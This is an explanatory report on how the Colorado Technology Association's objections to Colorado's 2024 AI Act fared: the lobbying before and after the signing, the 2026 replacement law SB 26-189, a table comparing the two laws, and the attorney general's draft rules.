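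Polis and CTA both worried about the burden on companies and the effect on Colorado's technology industry, and both named consumer appeals as part of the problem. Polis also objected to liability regardless of intent and called for federal preemption, but neither point appears in the published parts of CTA's letter. CTA complained about the definition of AI, which the press reports on Polis's statement do not mention.

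Even the shared concerns are weak evidence that CTA influenced Polis. Its letter reached him at most a day before he signed, after the US Chamber and Chamber of Progress had written. He had been a technology entrepreneur, and his technology office had raised doubts about the bill in April. Earlier in May, he had also spoken of using the delay to make improvements. CTA may have reinforced views he already held, or its earlier private lobbying may have helped form them, but the 16 May letter probably did little of either.

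### The joint letter of 24 May

A week after the signing, 16 organizations wrote to thank Polis for his statement and accept his offer of further talks. The signatories included TechNet, Chamber of Progress, the Colorado Hospital Association and the Rocky Mountain AI Interest Group. They acknowledged that the sponsors had made some improvements, but said that the "overwhelming majority" of their concerns remained. They asked to join a task force such as the one in HB 24-1468. AFSA, a trade group for consumer lenders, has published the letter.

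They described the process as rushed and "unprecedented" because key decisions had depended on the Connecticut bill. They called the effort a "valiant attempt" to spare companies a patchwork of state rules, but Connecticut's bill had died, leaving Colorado as the only state with the rules.

Their claim that there had not been adequate input needs some qualification, because the letter ends with a list of communications during the session. These include two letters from TechNet to the sponsors, one from the hospital association, and Chamber of Progress's written and spoken testimony. The groups had stated their case repeatedly, so their real grievance was that lawmakers had accepted too little of it or had settled the text elsewhere.

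The signatories also disagreed with Polis's main reason for signing. They argued that a later start would not reduce the risks to Colorado businesses if the provisions stayed the same. They also thought the attorney general's power to write rules, which Rodriguez had hoped companies would welcome, created even more uncertainty.

CTA did not sign the joint letter, so the letter's more detailed arguments, including those about Connecticut and the attorney general's rules, cannot be taken as CTA's own. Its absence does not show that it disagreed, since it had complained of a rushed process in its own letter eight days earlier, and the US Chamber and the Consumer Technology Association did not sign the joint letter either.

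## What became of the association's objections after the signing?

Lawmakers tried twice to revise SB 24-205 in 2025 and delayed it. In May 2026 they replaced it with SB 26-189, which CTA supported. The new law dropped the duty of care and the duty to report discrimination to the attorney general, and it brought back a cure period. It still lets people contest any adverse decision, a provision CTA had objected to in its letter to Polis.

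### The pledge and the December proposals

On 13 June 2024, Polis, Attorney General Phil Weiser and Rodriguez promised in an open letter to revise the act before it took effect. They acknowledged warnings from Colorado businesses that a broad definition of AI, combined with duties to disclose risks in advance, could be very expensive. They proposed narrowing the law to the riskiest systems and focusing it on developers instead of small companies that use other people's software. The attorney general would investigate problems after the fact, and the start date could change.

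The most surprising promise in the letter, which the bill's own sponsor signed, was to clarify that the right to appeal meant an appeal to the attorney general. The act gave rejected applicants an appeal to the company itself, so the letter presented the removal of this right as a clarification.

The legislative task force that HB 24-1468 had widened to cover AI then took up the subject. On 20 December, Mark Champoux presented proposals to it for CTA "and its partners", TechNet and the Colorado Chamber of Commerce. They are much more specific than the published parts of CTA's May letter, though CTA shared them with two other groups. Champoux (2024), in *Proposals to Improve SB24-205*, began with the June letter and then asked lawmakers to:

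- narrow the definitions of "algorithmic discrimination", "high-risk AI system", "consequential decision" and "substantial factor"
- replace the right to appeal with a chance to report concerns to the attorney general
- restore the cure period
- end the mandatory reporting of discrimination, and limit other disclosures to the attorney general to cases where he had reasonable cause to investigate

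A longer list of secondary requests included a start date in 2027, limits on the attorney general's power to write rules, and better protection of trade secrets. The three groups asked only for clarifications to the duty of care. They left the definition of AI off their list, although CTA had told Polis that the definition could describe all software. Narrowing "high-risk" would have had much the same effect as narrowing that definition.

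Thirteen labor, consumer and civil rights groups asked lawmakers for nearly the opposite in a joint statement on the Consumer Federation of America's website. They wanted to keep the broad definition of covered systems, which made the law harder to evade, as well as the impact assessments and the appeal to a human. They also wanted a ban on discriminatory systems, fewer legal defenses for companies, and a right for consumers and district attorneys to sue. The signatories included the Colorado AFL-CIO, which had testified against the bill in 2024.

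The two sides were arguing partly about the same trade-off. A definition narrow enough to exclude harmless software also makes it easier for an employer to argue that its hiring tool is not covered.

### From opposition to support

Rodriguez first tried to revise the law with SB 25-318. When a Senate committee heard the bill on 5 May 2025, four witnesses for CTA opposed it, including Jon Nordmark and CTA's chief executive, Brittany Morris Saunders, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB25-318* (2025). CTA's position was firmer than it had been in 2024, and firmer than that of TechNet, which still wanted amendments. The summary does not give CTA's reasons.

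The attorney general's objections are better documented. Weiser (2025), in *Attorney General Phil Weiser Testimony on Senate Bill 25-318*, called the 2024 law "problematic" and the new bill inadequate to fix it. He wrote that the 2024 bill had moved too quickly and that AI is hard to distinguish from other software. CTA had told Polis much the same a year earlier. Weiser suggested that deployers could at first be required only to disclose that they used AI, not to write costly impact assessments. If lawmakers could not fix the law in the time left, he wanted it delayed by one year.

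Rodriguez moved to postpone his own bill indefinitely, and the committee agreed 5 to 2. The Colorado Sun (2025) reported that a last attempt to delay the 2024 law also failed that spring. This was risky for CTA because the original law was still due to take effect on 1 February 2026.

Polis put the law on the agenda of a special session in August 2025. Business Law Today's *Colorado's AI Act* reports four competing bills and more than 150 lobbyists. Rodriguez's bill, SB 25B-004, had its committee hearing on 21 August, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB25B-004* (2025). Negotiators then reached a tentative deal to simplify disclosures and change how developers and deployers shared liability. The deal had collapsed by Monday 25 August.

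Accounts of the collapse differ. A critic quoted in the Alamosa Citizen said the tech industry had turned against the compromise overnight. In the Colorado Chamber of Commerce's *Colorado Chamber Statement on AI Legislation* (2025), Loren Furman said that the Chamber and CTA had negotiated in good faith, but that "certain groups" wanted a liability system no other state had. Her account places CTA in the negotiations but doesn't show whether CTA itself rejected the deal.

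Rodriguez then cut his bill down so that it only delayed the law until 30 June 2026. The legislature passed it on 26 August, and Polis signed it two days later, according to Plural's *SB 25B-004* (2025). Morris Saunders welcomed the time to work on "practical solutions", KUNC (2025) reported. In September, CTA and the Colorado Chamber argued in Colorado Politics' *From pause to possibility* (2025) that lawmakers should build on existing progress "rather than starting over".

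By the following May, CTA was supporting a bill that largely started over. The bill came from an 18-member group that Polis appointed in October 2025, in a format similar to one the Colorado Chamber had proposed, according to *New bill would narrow scope of Colorado's landmark 2024 AI law* (Woodruff, 2026). Some of the group's meetings were closed to the public. CTA had a seat and voted for the group's draft in March 2026 while asking for changes, as nearly every member did, according to *Colorado inches closer to new AI regulations* (Coltrain and Klamann). In 2024, CTA had only been able to ask lawmakers for amendments.

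SB 26-189 closely followed the group's draft. Morris Saunders and Annette Quintana supported it for CTA on 5 May 2026, exactly a year after they opposed SB 25-318 before the same committee. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB26-189* (2026) shows that the ACLU of Colorado and several consumer and disability groups also supported it. Consumer Reports, the only client to register in support of the 2024 bill, now wanted amendments.

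Industry groups were also divided. The Colorado Chamber took an "amend" position, though Furman thought the bill struck a reasonable balance, according to Colorado Politics' *Colorado lawmakers advance rewrite of 2024 law to regulate artificial intelligence* (2026). The Business Software Alliance (BSA) objected to the bill's "broad definitions and new liability regime".

### The objections under the new law

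Polis signed SB 26-189 on 14 May 2026, according to the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Act Proposed Rules* (2026). SB 26-189 applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027.

Some 2026 articles say that SB 24-205 took effect on 30 June. *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, says that the state scrapped it before that date, and Zweifel-Keegan (2026) calls it "never implemented" in *A view from DC*. The confusion is understandable because the new act postpones most of its own provisions until January, apparently including the repeal of the old ones. The gap between June and January mattered little in practice because Weiser had agreed in April to suspend enforcement after Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the 2024 law.

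The table compares the two laws on five of the subjects that CTA and its partners raised in December 2024.

| Subject | Request | SB 24-205 | SB 26-189 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth of definition | Narrow four key terms | Output must be capable of altering a decision | Output must actually affect a decision | Partly met |
| Duty of care | Clarify it | Reasonable care against discrimination | None | More than requested |
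| Appeal | Replace it with reports to the attorney general | Human review if technically feasible | Human review if commercially reasonable | Mostly not met |
| Cure period | Restore it | None | 60 days, until 2030 | Mostly met |
| Self-reporting | End it | Within 90 days | None | Met |

*Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) replaces "artificial intelligence" with "automated decision-making technology", defined as technology that processes personal data and uses computation to produce output that helps someone make a decision about an individual. The act excludes calculators, databases, spell-checkers and many spreadsheets, which partly addresses CTA's complaint about ordinary software. It also excludes chatbots if nobody markets them for consequential decisions and their terms of use forbid using them for such decisions. This would largely resolve Denver founder Logan Cerkovnik's worry about banks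 uploading loan applications to his language models.

The new definition is wider in one respect. It was unclear whether the 2024 law covered a program that scores rental applications by a fixed formula, but such a program certainly uses computation. But the new law also requires the output to "materially influence" a decision, which means it must be more than a trivial factor and affect the outcome. If a landlord reads the score and ignores it, the program probably falls outside the law.

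Zweifel-Keegan points out that the new law, SB 26-189, has no exemption for small companies. Losing the exemption matters less to them because the new law also drops the main duties from which the 2024 law had exempted them.

Companies no longer have a specific duty to use reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, but they remain liable under existing discrimination law. Courts must divide the fault between developer and deployer. A developer is not liable if a customer used its product in a way the developer had not intended, advertised or agreed to. But a contract between the two generally cannot shift liability for one company's own discrimination to the other. BSA disliked these liability rules. They may matter more to a software company than the old duty did, because a person who sues under existing law does not have to wait for the attorney general.

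The bookkeeper and the 389 other applicants whom the Grand Junction trucking company rejected could still appeal by asking for a human review, without alleging discrimination. The company would have 30 days to explain what role the software had played, though the act no longer explicitly requires it to give the principal reasons for the decision. The bookkeeper could have false information corrected, but not the score.

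The reviewer must have training and the authority to override the decision, must look at the underlying evidence, and may not simply default to the software's output. These requirements are more demanding than the 2024 wording, but the company has to offer a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", so it can now argue that 390 careful reviews would cost too much. CTA got this cost-based limit but did not get the appeal redirected to the attorney general.

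The attorney general must give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing if he thinks a fix is possible, but he can skip this step for knowing or repeated violations. The group's draft had allowed up to 90 days with no end date, which Rodriguez compared to a "get-out-of-jail-free card". The final cure period expires on 1 January 2030.

Companies no longer have to tell the attorney general when they discover discrimination; instead, they have to keep records for three years. The clause that let him demand documents without an investigation is also gone.

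### The charge about money

Rodriguez sponsored the replacement but was unhappy with it. He told the committee on 5 May 2026 that his 2024 law could not withstand the "massive amounts of money" that technology companies were spending to influence AI policy, according to Westword's *“Massive Amounts of Money” Doomed Colorado’s Landmark 2024 AI Law, Says Sponsor* (2026). He also called the replacement a response to the Trump administration's different approach to regulating AI. Days earlier, he had said in a press release that it struck "an appropriate balance".

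Westword gives no lobbying figures for any company or trade group, and there seems to be no public total for CTA's spending on the law. CTA's own revenue would not have paid for extensive lobbying, but the large companies with people on its Policy Council could spend their own money.

Industry argued that the 2024 law was unworkable. Adam Burrows, an investor who sat on the governor's group, told Coltrain and Klamann that it placed "massive, unnecessary and pointless burdens on businesses". He said it would have affected all of his firm's Colorado companies. Lisa Frizell, the Senate minority leader, said the law had driven some technology businesses out of the state, though CBS News' *Colorado lawmakers pass new AI Act after years-long battle* does not name any. Nobody could measure the cost of compliance in Colorado, because the state never enforced the law.

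Weiser's testimony is stronger evidence for industry's side because he thought the law would not work even though it gave his own office new powers. However, he also wrote that it could be reasonable to require developers to test their systems. Rodriguez complained that SB 26-189 required "no testing", so industry's case against the old law does not fully explain why so little of it remained.

### The attorney general's rules

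CTA and its partners wanted to limit the attorney general's power to write rules. SB 26-189 instead requires him to adopt rules on disclosures and human review by 1 January 2027 and lets him clarify what "materially influence" means. His office will therefore partly determine how far the new law meets CTA's objections.

The Colorado Attorney General's office filed draft rules on 11 August 2026 and took comments until 26 October, according to its *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. It issued a revised draft on 6 October. Under that draft, software is presumed to have influenced a decision if the decision-maker saw its output and the outcome was consistent with it. If the recruiter read the bookkeeper's low score, studied her application and rejected her for an unrelated reason, the company would have to show that the recruiter had judged independently.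 Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, objected that this presumption confuses correlation with causation and discourages companies from having people review decisions at all. He also considered the rule on human review more prescriptive than the act.

Consumer groups had the opposite worry. EPIC, a privacy nonprofit, told the hearing on 26 October that many of the draft rules would let deployers keep avoiding responsibility for harm. It is unclear which of the draft rules CTA supports.

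Business groups at the hearing also complained about the tight schedule, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. Crenshaw asked for at least 12 months between the final rules and the start of the duties. The attorney general's office has offered only to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations". Enforcement could start later than January, because Weiser's agreement with xAI covers any replacement law until a court rules on the company's request for an injunction, according to Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026). As of early December 2026, the office does not appear to have published final rules.
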